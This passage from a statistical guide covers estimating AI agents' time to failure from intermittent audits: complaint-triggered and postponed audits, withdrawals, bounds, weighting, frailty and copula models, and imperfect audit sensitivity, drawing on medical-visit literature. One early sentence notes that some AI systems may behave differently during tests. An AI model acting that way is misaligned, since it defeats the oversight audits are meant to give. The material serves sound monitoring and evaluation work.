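Fixed and random audit dates both satisfy the condition. Auditors may also choose the next date based on what they have already recorded, but not on anything that has happened since the last audit. Cook and Lawless (2021) explain this rule for patient visits in *Independence conditions and the analysis of life history studies with intermittent observation*. The *msm manual*, a guide to software for data from intermittent observation, calls the permitted scheme "doctor's care", because a doctor sees sicker patients sooner. It contrasts this with "patient self-selection", in which patients decide when to come.

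An auditor who finds near misses at month 3 can therefore bring the next audit forward. But if near misses also predict failure, the survival model has to include them. Suppose 100 agents have not failed by month 3. The 50 that had near misses have a hazard of 0.20 per month from then on, and the other 50 have a hazard of 0.05. Auditors check the riskier half at months 6 and 12 and the rest only at month 12.

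By month 6, about 30 of the 100 agents have failed, but Turnbull's procedure, applied to all of them together, estimates 32. The estimate is off because the procedure has to divide the safer agents' failures between the two periods using the riskier agents' timing. Fitting a separate curve to each group would avoid this error but leave the safer group's survival at month 6 unknown.

Cook and Lawless also assume that observing a process doesn't change it. But an audit that leads an operator to tighten an agent's permissions changes the agent's later hazard, and some systems may behave differently during tests.

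### Failures that trigger audits

Unplanned audits often follow complaints or anomalies. To see how this affects the estimate, suppose that systems have a constant hazard of 0.10 per month and one scheduled audit, at month 12. Half of all failures cause a complaint that leads to an immediate audit, and the other half go unnoticed until month 12.

When a complaint leads to an audit on date t, there is no earlier clean audit, so the auditors record the interval (0, t]. Out of 1,000 systems, they would record approximately:

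- 350 failures in an interval (0, t] that ends on the day of the failure
- 350 failures in the interval (0, 12]
- 300 systems still clean at month 12

Let λ be the true hazard, 0.10, and θ the hazard the analyst is trying to estimate. A system with the interval (0, t] adds ln(1 − e^(−θt)) to the log-likelihood, and the derivative of this with respect to θ is t/(e^(θt) − 1). A system still clean at month 12 adds −12θ, with a derivative of −12. The likelihood is highest where the derivatives add up to zero. Averaged over a very large number of systems, this gives the score equation

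½ ∫₀¹² λe^(−λt) × t/(e^(θt) − 1) dt + ½(1 − e^(−12λ)) × 12/(e^(12θ) − 1) − 12e^(−12λ) = 0

The integral covers the failures that caused complaints, the middle term covers the failures found at month 12, and the last term covers the clean systems.

At the true hazard, θ = 0.10, the three terms are 2.75, 1.81 and −3.61. Their sum is positive (0.94), so the likelihood is still rising and the estimate must be higher. The terms sum to zero at θ = 0.117, where they are 2.25, 1.36 and −3.61, so this is the analyst's estimate. It overestimates the hazard by 17% and puts the median time to failure at 5.9 months instead of 6.9.

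Without complaints, the auditors would find all the failures at month 12. Another 1.81 would replace the integral, and the equation would balance at a hazard of 0.10. Complaints cause the error because each one triggers an audit right after a failure. If a complaint arrives at month 8, the failure happened at month 8, but the likelihood covers every possible failure time since deployment. With a hazard of 0.10, the expected failure time within that interval is 3.5 months. If the auditors can establish that the failure happened on the day of the complaint, they should record that date instead of an interval.

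More data do not correct the error. The score equation contains the share of systems with each kind of record, not their number. As the number of systems grows, the observed shares settle at the values in the equation, and the estimate settles at 0.117. The usual 95% confidence interval, centred on that value, shrinks around it:

| Number of systems | 95% confidence interval for the hazard | Includes the true value of 0.10? |
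|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.088 to 0.146 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.108 to 0.126 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.114 to 0.120 | No |

More flexible models do worse on these data. The interval for every recorded failure starts at deployment, so all these intervals include the period before the earliest complaint. Turnbull's estimate puts all the failures in that period, because this gives every interval the highest possible probability. With 1,000 systems, the earliest complaint would probably come on the first day, and the estimate would show 70% of systems failing that day and none during the rest of the year. The estimate at month 12 is still right, because the auditors know by then whether each system has failed.

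A Weibull model can approximate the same curve arbitrarily closely as its shape parameter k approaches zero. An analyst would then conclude that the hazard falls steeply with age, although the true hazard is constant. The constant-hazard model is off by only 17% because its formula rules out such a curve.

Frequent scheduled audits reduce the bias because each interval starts at the last clean audit instead of at deployment. With quarterly audits, the constant-hazard estimate falls to 0.104. A rough calculation explains the remaining error. If τ is the gap between scheduled audits, a failure that causes a complaint happens on average about τ/2 after the last clean audit, and the likelihood places it about halfway back to that audit, or τ/4 too early. If this happens to half of the failures, the average error is τ/8. The average time to failure is 1/λ, so the hazard is too high by a fraction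 of about λτ/8, or 4% for quarterly audits.

Complaints can also distort comparisons. Suppose customer-facing and internal agents have the same hazard of 0.10 and one scheduled audit at month 12, but only customers complain. The estimated hazards would be 0.117 for customer-facing agents and 0.100 for internal agents. A Weibull model with a shared shape of 1, or a neural network with a constant baseline, would attribute the difference to agent type. Adding agent type as a covariate does not help, because audit dates still depend on failure times among customer-facing agents.

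A failure prompted Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts in August 2026, but the transcripts were dated, so the timing of the search did not affect the recorded failure times. When an audit finds only lasting damage, such as a false entry in an agent's memory, the audit's timing can affect them.

### Other practices that break the assumption

An anomaly may come before a failure instead of after it. Suppose that half of all failures happen just after an unplanned audit at month t, prompted by the agent's odd behavior. The audit finds no failure, so the agent stays in service until the next scheduled audit at month 12. The failure lies at the start of the recorded interval (t, 12], but the likelihood places it too late on average. With a true hazard of 0.10, the same kind of score equation gives an estimate of 0.086.

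The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the signs that prompt an audit tend to come before or after the failure. If an operator's alarms come before some failures and after others, the two errors may partly cancel, but we cannot tell from the intervals by how much.

Operators may also postpone audits of systems they suspect have failed, perhaps to repair them first. Suppose auditors plan to check every system at months 6 and 12. With a hazard of 0.10, 45% of the systems have failed by month 6. The operators of half of these failed systems postpone the audit to month 12, while all the systems that have not failed are audited on time.

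The postponed systems have the interval (0, 12], although all of them failed in the first six months. Turnbull's procedure divides them between the two halves of the year in the same proportion as the other failures, so it estimates that 33% of systems had failed by month 6, instead of 45%. A constant-hazard model gives a hazard of 0.093. In the earlier example of four systems that missed their first audit, the same procedure would be correct if they missed it for reasons unrelated to their failures.

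If the operator postpones an audit, repairs the system and removes the evidence, the failure may never enter the data, which lowers the estimate further. A legal deadline, such as New York City's for bias audits of AI hiring tools, limits how long the operator can delay an audit, but the date chosen within that limit can still depend on how the tool is performing.

Updates can bias the estimated hazard in either direction. Suppose an operator updates different agents at different ages and audits each agent a week after its update. If a new version soon causes an agent to fail, the failure occurs in the last week of the interval between audits. A constant-hazard model spreads the probability of failure over the whole interval, so the estimated hazard is too high. If the operator instead audits each agent just before its update, failures caused by the new version occur near the start of the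 next interval, and the estimate is too low.

Including the version as a time-varying covariate can restore independence if each update date was chosen for reasons unrelated to the agent's hidden condition. If every agent receives the update at the same age, all agents have the same audit dates and independence holds even without the covariate. The survival model still needs to allow for a jump in the hazard at that age.

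Withdrawing systems that show early signs of trouble lowers the estimated hazard. Suppose the true hazard is 0.10, audits are very frequent, and the operator withdraws half of the systems just before they would have failed. The analyst treats each withdrawn system as right-censored on the day it is withdrawn. Only half of the failures remain in the data, while the total time in service hardly changes, so the estimated hazard is 0.05.

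That figure is the correct rate of failures per month of service under the operator's policy. But the survival curve calculated from it implies that 45% of systems fail within a year, which is wrong with or without the policy. If the operator stopped withdrawing systems, 70% would fail within a year, whereas if it continued, 35% would fail and another 35% would leave service early.

Cancer screening has a similar problem, because doctors may treat an early lesion before it becomes cancer. *A Comparison of Methods for Modeling Multistate Cancer Progression Using Screening Data* compares models for screening programmes in which this treatment ends observation. It still assumes that, among people with the same characteristics, screening dates are independent of how fast the disease progresses.

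### What the intervals cannot reveal

Independent censoring is sufficient for the interval likelihood to work, but it is not strictly necessary. Oller and colleagues derived a weaker requirement, the constant-sum condition, in their 2003 working paper and published it in a 2004 article, *Interval censoring*. For intervals that can take separate values, it is

∑ P(L = l, R = r) / [S(l) − S(r)] = 1

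The sum is over all intervals that contain date t, and it must equal 1 for every date on which a failure could happen. For continuous dates, an integral replaces the sum.

The constant-sum condition requires the true survival curve to pass, in unlimited data, the same check that Gentleman and Geyer apply to Turnbull's estimate. If it does, an analyst who maximizes the interval likelihood is estimating the true curve.

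The true curve fails this check when complaints trigger audits. In the example with one scheduled audit, the sum at date t is

½ + ½ ln[(1 − e^(−12λ)) / (1 − e^(−λt))]

| Failure date | Sum at the true hazard of 0.10 |
|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1.50 |
| Month 3 | 1.00 |
| Month 6 | 0.72 |
| Month 12 | 0.50 |

If Turnbull's procedure started from the true curve, its first round would multiply the probability of failing around each date by this sum. It would raise the probability by half around month 1 and cut it by half around month 12. Further rounds would keep moving failures towards the start.

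Oller and colleagues also give a simpler check for the violation when failure times are continuous. Divide each interval's contribution by the probability that a failure falls within that interval. At every date, the total for intervals ending there must then equal the total for intervals beginning there. In the example, intervals end throughout the year as complaints come in, but none begins between deployment and month 12. If audit dates were chosen without regard to failures, some audits would find systems that had not yet failed, and intervals would begin at those dates too.

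The constant-sum condition can hold even when failure times and audit dates are related. Oller and colleagues give an example with one audit per system and log-normal failure and audit ages. The logarithms of the two ages have the same mean, standard deviations of 0.5 for failures and 1 for audits, and a correlation of 0.8, so systems that fail late tend to be audited late. With these values, the share of failed systems among those audited at any age happens to equal the share of all systems that have failed by that age. The interval likelihood therefore gives the right answer, although an operator could hardly arrange this in practice.

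The three statisticians later proved in a second article, *Interval censoring* (2007), that the failure-time distribution is not identifiable outside the class of constant-sum models. Different distributions of T can then produce exactly the same distribution of recorded intervals, so no amount of interval data can show which one is correct. Within the class, the probabilities of failing in the observable intervals are identifiable.

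The complaint example shows how different the possible explanations can be. Suppose 70% of systems in another fleet fail on the first day and the rest last more than a year. Auditors choose half of the systems at random for an extra audit during the year, on dates distributed like those of the complaints. At month 12, they also check every system that has not yet failed an audit.

If both fleets record dates in whole days, their intervals have the same distribution, so an analyst who has only the intervals cannot tell the fleets apart. About 35% of systems have an interval (0, t] that ends during the year, 35% have (0, 12], and 30% are clean at month 12. In one fleet, the hazard is 0.10 throughout and complaints determine half of the audit dates. In the other, all failures happen on the first day and the audit dates are independent of them.

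The complete audit logs of the two fleets would differ, because some of the extra audits in the second fleet would find clean systems, whereas every audit after a complaint finds a failure. But the interval for a system that was clean at month 5 and again at month 12 is (12, ∞), which omits the earlier clean result. This is one reason to keep the full list of audits and record why each took place.

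Oller and colleagues examined whether interval data alone can show that the constant-sum condition fails. If audits and failures share the same finite set of possible dates, as they do when everyone records whole days within a fixed period, some survival curve always satisfies the condition. Such records can therefore never disprove it, even when the true curve violates it.

Current status data can sometimes show that audit ages and failure times are related. If they are unrelated, the share of systems found to have failed cannot decrease with audit age, except by chance. Oller and colleagues cite a test for such a decrease that Rabinowitz proposed in 2000. A clear decrease might mean, for example, that operators postpone audits until they have repaired their systems.

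But a rising share does not prove that the audit ages are harmless. In the log-normal example, where audit ages vary more than failure ages, the share rises with age for every possible correlation. The test therefore could not detect a problem even if the correlation were far from the one value at which the errors cancel.

### Evidence from medical visits

Doctors often see patients because something is wrong, so medical records give some idea of how common and serious the problem may be for AI audits. Wiegrebe, Piller and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-state Models For Disease Histories Based On Longitudinal Data* that in registry data, less healthy people tend to have shorter gaps between visits and are also more likely to have events. Shorter gaps leave less uncertainty about when an event happened, but they also make the visit dates informative about the person's health.

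Cook and Lawless measured the effect in simulations of 1,000 people. Each visit was scheduled half a time unit after the last, unless illness prompted an earlier one. People made unscheduled visits ten times as often when ill as when healthy. The ordinary likelihood did not account for this difference.

In one simulation, people fell ill and recovered repeatedly. The ordinary likelihood overestimated the rate of falling ill by about 33%, and its 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value in 500 repetitions. In another, the disease had three stages and could only get worse. The ordinary likelihood overestimated the rate of first falling ill by only about 5%, but its confidence intervals contained the true value just 67% of the time. It underestimated the rate of moving from the second stage to the third by about 16%.

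Cook and Lawless conclude that reversible processes are more vulnerable to bias from the timing of audits. If an AI agent's fault disappears when it restarts, scheduled audits will miss many faults, while audits prompted by a complaint will catch them in progress. A false entry that stays in the agent's memory is more like the disease that cannot improve. The simulations also suggest that complaints cause less bias if scheduled audits are frequent enough to usually happen before a complaint.

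Cook and Lawless found a more reassuring result in real patients with psoriatic arthritis. They estimated that visits prompted by the disease became more frequent as damage spread, from 0.30 per year in patients with no damaged joints to 0.50 in those with three or more. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but allowing for it hardly changed the estimated rate of first joint damage. For the first two and a half years after diagnosis, the estimate was 0.045 per year, compared with 0.046 from the ordinary likelihood.

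The visit rates differed by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of ten in the simulations, and only about a third of the visits counted as prompted by the disease. The clinic had not recorded why patients came, so Cook and Lawless labelled a visit as prompted by the disease if it came more than 18 months after the last one or if a blood test showed high inflammation. These labels are only a rough guide, so the small difference does not prove that the true bias was small.

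Medical researchers seldom examine whether the timing of visits biases their results. *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care* (Farzanfar, Abumuamar and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 44 studies that followed patients through their ordinary medical visits. In 41 (93%), the researchers had not investigated what predicted the visit times. Thirty-eight studies gave too little information to judge whether the timing could have biased the results. The other six all needed a method that allowed for informative visits, but only one used such a method.

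Those six may not be typical, because researchers who report more about visits may have had a reason to look at them. Farzanfar and colleagues also excluded time-to-event studies, so their percentages do not directly measure practice in survival analysis. But recent work in that field often makes the same assumption. For example, *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* assumes that visits do not depend on whether a person has the disease, although it acknowledges that patients with symptoms may come earlier.

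## What can still be estimated when audits depend on failures?

The safest remedies change which audits take place and what auditors record, because they require few assumptions about how audits and failures are related. If the audits are already done, an analyst can calculate the range of estimates that fit the records. Models of the audit process give a single estimate, but it can depend heavily on assumptions that can't be checked against the records.

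### Keeping some audits independent of failures

Operators should still investigate complaints, but they can also audit every system on dates that don't depend on its behaviour. Fixed and random dates both keep the censoring independent, as *A Bayesian accelerated failure time model for interval censored three-state screening outcomes* (2021) confirms. Random dates also prevent teams from timing repairs just before an audit.

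The record of each audit should contain the planned date, the actual date, the reason and the result, even if the audit found no failure. The analyst can then estimate the time to first failure from the scheduled audits alone, provided that failures leave lasting evidence and systems that have not failed stay in service unchanged. If a complaint leads to a failure being found between scheduled audits, the analyst treats it as having happened by the next scheduled audit.

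In the earlier example, half of all failures led to complaints before the only scheduled audit at month 12, and the estimated hazard was 0.117 instead of 0.10. The analyst can correct this by replacing every interval (0, t] with (0, 12]. About 700 of the 1,000 systems failed by month 12, so the estimate becomes −ln(0.30)/12, or 0.10. This works even if the operator shut down each failed system right after the complaint, because the auditors already know that its first failure has happened.

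Ignoring the complaint dates loses little information if the hazard is constant. The single audit at month 12 keeps 89% of the information that exact failure dates over the year would provide. But it gives no information about the shape of the curve.

If complaints follow failures almost immediately, the analyst can instead enter the complaint date as the failure time. Let q be the share of failures that cause a complaint, and f(t) the probability density of the failure time. A failure with a complaint contributes q × f(t) to the likelihood, and a silent one contributes (1 − q) × [S(L) − S(R)]. If q is the same at every age, it does not affect which curve fits best. The bias disappears in the example because the three terms of the score equation at the true hazard become 1.81, 1.81 and −3.61, which sum to zero apart from rounding.

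The bias returns if q changes with age. Suppose users watch new systems closely, so that 80% of failures in the first six months cause complaints but only 20% of later ones do. Most silent failures are then late ones, but the likelihood is calculated as if their timing were typical of all failures. The estimated hazard is about 0.11, while the scheduled audit alone still gives 0.10.

Quarterly scheduled audits let the analyst check q, because they show the quarter of every failure, silent or not. If the share of failures with complaints differs between quarters, the analyst can give each quarter its own q and assume only that q is constant within the quarter.

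*Modelling longitudinal binary outcomes with outcome dependent observation times* (Martins, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) analyses a malaria study in Uganda that used a similar design. Clinics tested 988 children every three months and also whenever they had symptoms, and recorded which kind of visit each was.

Malaria infections can clear between visits, so the routine tests show how many children are infected at a given age, not how many have ever been infected. Martins and colleagues convert one into the other with the formula

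λ = (I′ + γI) / (1 − I)

where λ is the infection rate among uninfected children, I is the share infected, I′ is the slope of that share with age, and γ is the rate at which infections clear. The same formula applies to AI faults that disappear, for instance when an agent restarts. If 10% of agents are faulty at every scheduled audit and faults last a month on average, new faults arise at a rate of 0.11 per month. If faults last only a week, the rate is 0.48. The scheduled audits are identical in both cases, so the operator needs separate evidence of how long faults last.

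### Bounds for systems that leave without an audit

Suppose auditors find that 25 of 100 systems have failed by month 6. The operator withdraws 15 of the other 75 before the next audit, and nobody checks them. At month 12, auditors find that 15 of the remaining 60 have failed.

If all 100 systems had stayed in service, at least 25 + 15 = 40 would have failed by month 12. The total would be 55 if every withdrawn system had also failed. The share that would have failed by month 12 is therefore between 40% and 55%, whatever the operator's reasons for the withdrawals.

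Under independent censoring, the withdrawn systems would have failed as often as the 60 that stayed, which is 15/60, or 25%. Applying this rate to all 75 systems gives 18.75 failures after month 6, for a total of 25 + 18.75 = 43.75 failures among the 100 systems, or 43.75%. The auditors observed 40 of these failures, and the other 3.75 come from the assumption.

The analyst can vary that assumption. If the withdrawn systems had r times the hazard of the others from month 6, each would have had a probability of 1 − 0.75^r of failing by month 12.

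| Relative hazard of withdrawn systems (r) | Chance that a withdrawn system fails by month 12 | Share of all systems failing by month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 42.0% |
| 1 | 25% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 44% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 68% | 50.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 55.0% |

If the operator plans to replace the fleet when more than half of the systems would fail within a year, the decision depends on whether r is above 3.8. People who know why the systems were withdrawn may be able to judge whether it is, even if they cannot give an exact value of r.

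The bounds do not include sampling error. With 100 systems, 95% confidence limits widen the range to about 30% to 65%. With 1,000 systems and the same proportions, the range would be about 37% to 58%. Adding more systems cannot narrow it to less than 15 percentage points, because that much comes from the missing audits, but auditing systems at withdrawal can. If auditors had checked the 15 systems as they left and found that six had already failed, the range would be 46% to 55% before sampling error.

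Bounds also help with postponed audits. In the earlier example, 45% of systems had failed by month 6, but the operators of half of these postponed the audit to month 12. The auditors therefore saw 23% failed at month 6 and had no result for another 23%, so the bounds are 23% and 45%. Turnbull's estimate was 33%, between the two bounds. The true share was equal to the upper bound because operators postponed audits only for failed systems.

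Cook and Lawless (2020), in *Failure time studies with intermittent observation and losses to follow-up*, use a three-state model to describe failure and loss to follow-up jointly. They report that fitting this model reduces the effect of losses that depend on failure. For audits, the states could be clean, failed and withdrawn, with one failure rate and separate withdrawal rates for clean and failed systems.

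In the example of 100 systems, this model has three rates to estimate for the period after month 6. The record supplies only two independent proportions, because the shares of clean, failed and withdrawn systems add up to one. As a result, different assumptions can fit the counts perfectly and still give different answers. The model gives 43.75% if clean and failed systems leave at the same rate, and 55% if only failed systems leave.

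Exact withdrawal dates can help to choose between them. If only failed systems leave, withdrawals should be rare just after the clean audit at month 6 and more common later. But the same pattern would appear if the operator retired clean systems more often as they aged. *A new perspective on loss to follow-up* points out that the observed data alone cannot establish whether independence holds.

### Weighting by the chance of an audit

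If recorded warning signs determine which systems get audited, the analyst can correct for the selection by weighting each audited system by one divided by its probability of being audited, much as case-cohort studies do. Suppose logs show anomalies in 100 of 400 agents. Auditors check 80 of these 100 and find that 40 have failed. They also check 60 of the other 300 and find that 6 have failed. Overall, 46 of the 140 audited agents, or 33%, have failed.

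The agents with anomalies had an 80% chance of an audit, so each audited one counts as 1.25 agents. The others had a 20% chance, so each audited one counts as five. The weighted number of failures is 40 × 1.25 + 6 × 5 = 80 out of 400, or 20%.

Medical researchers use a version for irregular visits called inverse-intensity-of-visit weighting. They use regression to estimate how the rate of visits depends on each patient's history, then base the weights on the inverse of that rate. Zhu, Lawless and Cotton (2018), in *Nonparametric analysis of dependently interval‐censored failure time data*, extended it to estimates that don't assume a formula for the survival curve. Zhu, Chen and Lawless, in *Semiparametric analysis of interval-censored failure time data with outcome-dependent observation schemes*, combined the weights with regression on yes-or-no results and smoothing over time.

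The weights can also account for withdrawals. *Inverse‐Intensity‐Weighted Generalized Estimating Equations With Irregularly Measured Longitudinal Data and Informative Dropout* multiplies the visit rate by the probability that a person has not yet dropped out. An agent with an 80% chance of still being in service and, if it is, a 25% chance of an audit has a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.25), or 5.

The accuracy of the weights depends on how well the record explains why audits took place. According to *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, leaving out any variable related to the visits causes bias. In the example, the correction assumes that the 240 unaudited agents without anomalies fail as often as the 60 audited ones. If auditors chose those 60 after hearing rumours of trouble, the 20% estimate is too high.

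Weighting also cannot correct for audits triggered by failures. When complaints come only from failed systems, a clean system has no chance of a complaint-driven audit, so no weight can make the failed systems represent it. Weighting suits audits prompted by warning signs that appear in both failed and clean systems. Even then, an audited system that had a 1% chance of being audited counts as 100 systems, and a few such systems can dominate the estimate.

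### Modelling failures and audits together

Some systems may be both more likely to fail and more closely watched, for reasons that nobody recorded. A shared frailty represents this by letting one hidden factor Z affect both processes:

failure hazard = Z × h₀(t)  
audit rate = Z^c × a₀(t)

Here a₀(t) is the audit rate for a system with Z = 1. If c is 0, audits are unrelated to frailty. If c is 1, a system with twice the hazard gets twice as many audits. The analyst estimates c partly from whether frequently audited systems tend to fail sooner, and averages the likelihood over an assumed distribution of Z.

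The usual model also assumes that failures and audits are independent once Z is known. That may be reasonable if auditors visit risky systems more often. It is wrong when complaints trigger audits, because the chance of an audit then jumps when the system fails, whatever its frailty. *Shared parameter modeling of longitudinal data allowing for possibly informative visiting process* relaxes the assumption by letting failures and audits each depend directly on the recorded history as well as on Z.

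Martins and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling routine tests as yes-or-no results and visits for symptomatic malaria as events with their own hazard. Random effects for the child and the household connect the two parts. In simulations based on the Ugandan data, this method had the smallest bias, especially when positive tests within 35 days of each other counted as one infection. An operator could use the same structure for scheduled audits and complaints, but only if it has recorded the reason for each audit. Cook and Lawless developed likelihoods for records that identify only some of the reasons, and their simulations suggest that these joint models can give correct estimates if every part of the model is right.

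A simpler approach is to use the audit history as a covariate. Wiegrebe and colleagues suggest adding the number of visits or the average gap between them to a survival model. In their kidney data, the median gap between tests was 1.46 years for healthy people and 0.27 years for those with severe disease, so the gap alone is quite informative about a person's health. For AI systems, this covariate can improve predictions as long as the auditing policy stays the same. If the operator doubles the number of audits for everyone, the model would wrongly predict that every system has become riskier.

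*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a neural network called DeepJoint. It processes a patient's laboratory tests in order, including which tests doctors ordered and the time since the previous ones, and compresses them into a set of numbers. Three smaller networks use those numbers to predict when the next tests will happen, which tests they will be, and how long the patient will survive. The survival network is DeepSurv. Training all three together pushes the shared numbers to describe both the patient's risk and the doctors' behaviour.

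Jeanselme and colleagues used results from 21 kinds of test in the first 24 hours to predict later deaths among 31,692 intensive-care patients at one hospital. On a random split of the patients, DeepJoint was about as accurate as a network that received the same inputs but predicted only survival. A much simpler model, which used the latest results and the number of times doctors had ordered each test, was among the best.

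They then trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and evaluated them on weekend patients, whose testing patterns differed. They compared each model's C-index with that of a model trained on the same number of weekend patients. The average difference was 0.011 overall for both DeepJoint and the network that predicted only survival, and 0.015 to 0.020 for the other five methods. At 30 days, the difference was 0.013 for DeepJoint and 0.021 for the survival-only network.

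The standard deviations were about 0.01, so this is weak evidence that predicting the tests made the model more robust. The theoretical argument for it applies only to tiny changes in the observation pattern, and Jeanselme and colleagues say changes between medical settings are unlikely to be that small.

DeepJoint also worked with known dates of death, so it used the timing of tests to predict survival rather than to estimate when a hidden event had happened. Replacing its DeepSurv loss with the interval likelihood would not remove the bias from complaints, because predicting audit dates as an extra task does not change the likelihood's assumptions about those dates.

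### Copulas

The copulas mentioned earlier join the failure times of related units, but a copula 𝒞 can also join a system's failure time T and the time C at which the operator would withdraw it:

P(T ≤ t, C ≤ c) = 𝒞(F_T(t), F_C(c))

F_T(t) is the probability that a system fails by time t, and F_C(c) is the probability that its withdrawal time is c or earlier. Kendall's tau measures how strongly the two times depend on each other. For two systems chosen at random, it is the probability that the one with the later failure time also has the later withdrawal time, minus the probability that it has the earlier withdrawal time. Tau is 0 if the two times are independent and 1 if the system with the later failure time always has the later withdrawal time.

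With right-censored data, an analyst sees only the earlier of T and C. Anastasios Tsiatis showed in 1975 that such data cannot identify the joint distribution of T and C without further assumptions. Early copula methods therefore required the analyst to choose both the copula and the strength of dependence in advance.

Czado and Van Keilegom (2021), in *Dependent censoring based on copulas*, proved that the data can identify the dependence if T, C and the copula each follow a known type of formula and certain conditions hold. Their argument starts from the density of observed failures at time t:

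f_T(t) × [1 − P(C ≤ t | T = t)]

This is the density of all failures, multiplied by the chance that the operator has not already withdrawn the system. For many copulas, that chance approaches 1 at very early ages, so almost every early failure is observed. If T follows a Weibull distribution, the density's behaviour near age zero determines k and η, and therefore the whole curve. The same kind of argument identifies the distribution of C. The analyst can then infer the dependence between T and C by comparing the later failures that the curve predicts with those observed.

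The estimate of dependence is therefore extrapolated from one end of the curve. If the hazard changes after a few months in a way that the Weibull formula does not allow, the change can wrongly appear in the estimate as dependent withdrawals.

In simulations where the formulas were correct, the method estimated strong dependence well. In the first of two scenarios, the average estimates were between 0.48 and 0.51 when the true tau was 0.5. Weak dependence was harder to estimate. When the true tau was 0.2 in the same scenario, the average estimate with the Frank copula, one of the four tested, was 0.35 with 200 units and still 0.33 with 1,000.

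With real data, the analyst must also choose the formulas. Czado and Van Keilegom analysed 1,549 patients with pancreatic cancer, of whom 777 died of it. The other 772 were still alive or had died of something else. The table gives the estimated tau for each choice of formulas, and the median time to death from the cancer, calculated from the fitted parameters.

| Copula | Tau, log-normal times | Median (months) | Tau, Weibull times | Median (months) |
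|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 26 | 0 | 30 |
| Clayton | 0.12 | 24 | 0.00 | 30 |
| Frank | 0.80 | 14 | 0.30 | 25 |
| Gumbel | 0.97 | 11 | 0.98 | 13 |
| Gaussian | 0.99 | 11 | 0.99 | 13 |

All ten models predict that 49% to 52% of patients die of the cancer before censoring, close to the actual 50%, although the models' medians range from 11 to 30 months. The Gumbel copula with log-normal times had the highest likelihood, and Czado and Van Keilegom conclude that the data strongly favour dependence. But a tau of 0.97 would mean that the date of death almost determines the date of censoring. That is hard to believe for patients who were alive at the end of the study, because their censoring date depends mainly on when they were diagnosed.

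*Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates* (2026) treats the end of the study as a separate, independent kind of censoring. Auditors should likewise record whether the operator withdrew a system or it was still in service when the study ended.

Other extensions relax some of the formulas. *Smooth Transformation Models for Survival Analysis* (2024) describes a Gaussian copula result that allows a flexible proportional hazards model for failures but still needs a Weibull model for censoring. *Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees* (2023) uses a neural network to learn the copula within a broad family. *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models* (Delhelle and Van Keilegom, 2024) allows for units that never fail, which makes identification harder because immunity and dependent censoring can be hard to tell apart.

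These results all concern right-censored data with exact failure times. Czado and Van Keilegom's argument does not directly apply to audits at months 3, 6, 9 and 12, because such audits provide no information about how failures accumulate just after deployment. Delhelle and Van Keilegom mention one model for interval-censored data with dependent censoring and immune units, but note that it lacks a proof that the data identify its parameters.

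The closest counterparts are methods for current status data, where each system is audited only once, at age C. *A pool-adjacent-violators type algorithm for non-parametric estimation of current status data* (Titman, 2014) estimates the survival curve without assuming a formula for it, using a copula to model the dependence between failure time and C. *Copula-based analysis of dependent current status data with semiparametric linear transformation model* (2024) estimates the strength of that dependence together with the effects of covariates, but requires more assumptions about how those covariates act.

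### Reporting a range

An analyst can also use a copula without trying to estimate the dependence. Suppose each system has one audit, 20% of the audits take place by age three months, and 40% of the systems audited at that age have failed. With a Gaussian copula, a correlation ρ between audit and failure times gives

F_T(3) = Φ(ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.20) + √(1 − ρ²) × Φ⁻¹(0.40))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If ρ is 0, the share of all systems that have failed by three months is 40%. If ρ is 0.3, systems that fail early also tend to get early audits, so those audited at three months are worse than average and the share is only 31%. If ρ is −0.3, it is 50%.

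An operator learns more from the range of 31% to 50% than from any of the three figures alone, because the range shows how much the answer depends on something the audits did not measure. The range is useful only if the analyst can justify its limits, since otherwise they could make it as narrow or as wide as they like.

A small number of random audits can provide that justification. If auditors also check 100 randomly chosen systems at three months and find that 30 have failed, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 21% to 39%. This rules out a ρ of −0.3 but is consistent with a ρ of 0.3. The analyst can then use the plausible values of ρ to correct the estimates at ages without random audits, assuming the same copula applies there.

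## What if an audit misses a failure, and how often should audits be run?

The estimates so far assume that an audit finds every failure that is present and never reports one that isn't. Real audits make both errors. An audit's sensitivity, p, is the probability that it detects a failure that is present. Its specificity, q, is the probability that it reports no failure when there is none.

Suppose an agent is audited at months 3, 6 and 9, and it passes the first two audits and fails the third. If the audits are perfect, the failure began after month 6. If their sensitivity is 0.6, the failure could have begun at any time since deployment, even if there are no false alarms. The table gives the probability of these three results for each possible start time.

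| Failure began in | What must have happened | Probability of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Months 6–9 | Third audit detected it | 0.6 |
| Months 3–6 | Second audit missed it, third detected it | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| Months 0–3 | Two audits missed it, third detected it | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 |

If the three periods were equally likely beforehand, dividing each figure by their total, 0.936, gives probabilities of 64% for the last period, 26% for the middle one and 10% for the first. The failure could therefore have occurred anywhere in (0, 9], not just in (6, 9], although it most likely occurred in the last three months. If failures become rarer with age, in the ratio 18 to 12 to 9 as in the earlier example of 100 systems, the probabilities are 54% for the last period, 29% for the middle one and 17% for the first.

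### How missed failures change the curve

In that example, 18, 12, 9 and 7 systems failed in the four quarters. Suppose these are the true numbers, but each audit has a sensitivity of 0.6 and misses failures independently of the other audits.

| Quarter | Failures that began | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 8.2 |
| No failure by month 12 | 54 | 59.5 |

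The first audit misses 7.2 of the 18 failures. Those 7.2 are still present at month 6, along with 12 new ones, and the second audit finds 60% of the 19.2, or 11.5. An analyst who assumed the audits were perfect and drew the Weibull line with a ruler would get a shape k of 1.10 instead of 0.82, so the hazard would seem to rise slightly with age when it actually falls. About 9% of the systems that passed all four audits would already have failed.

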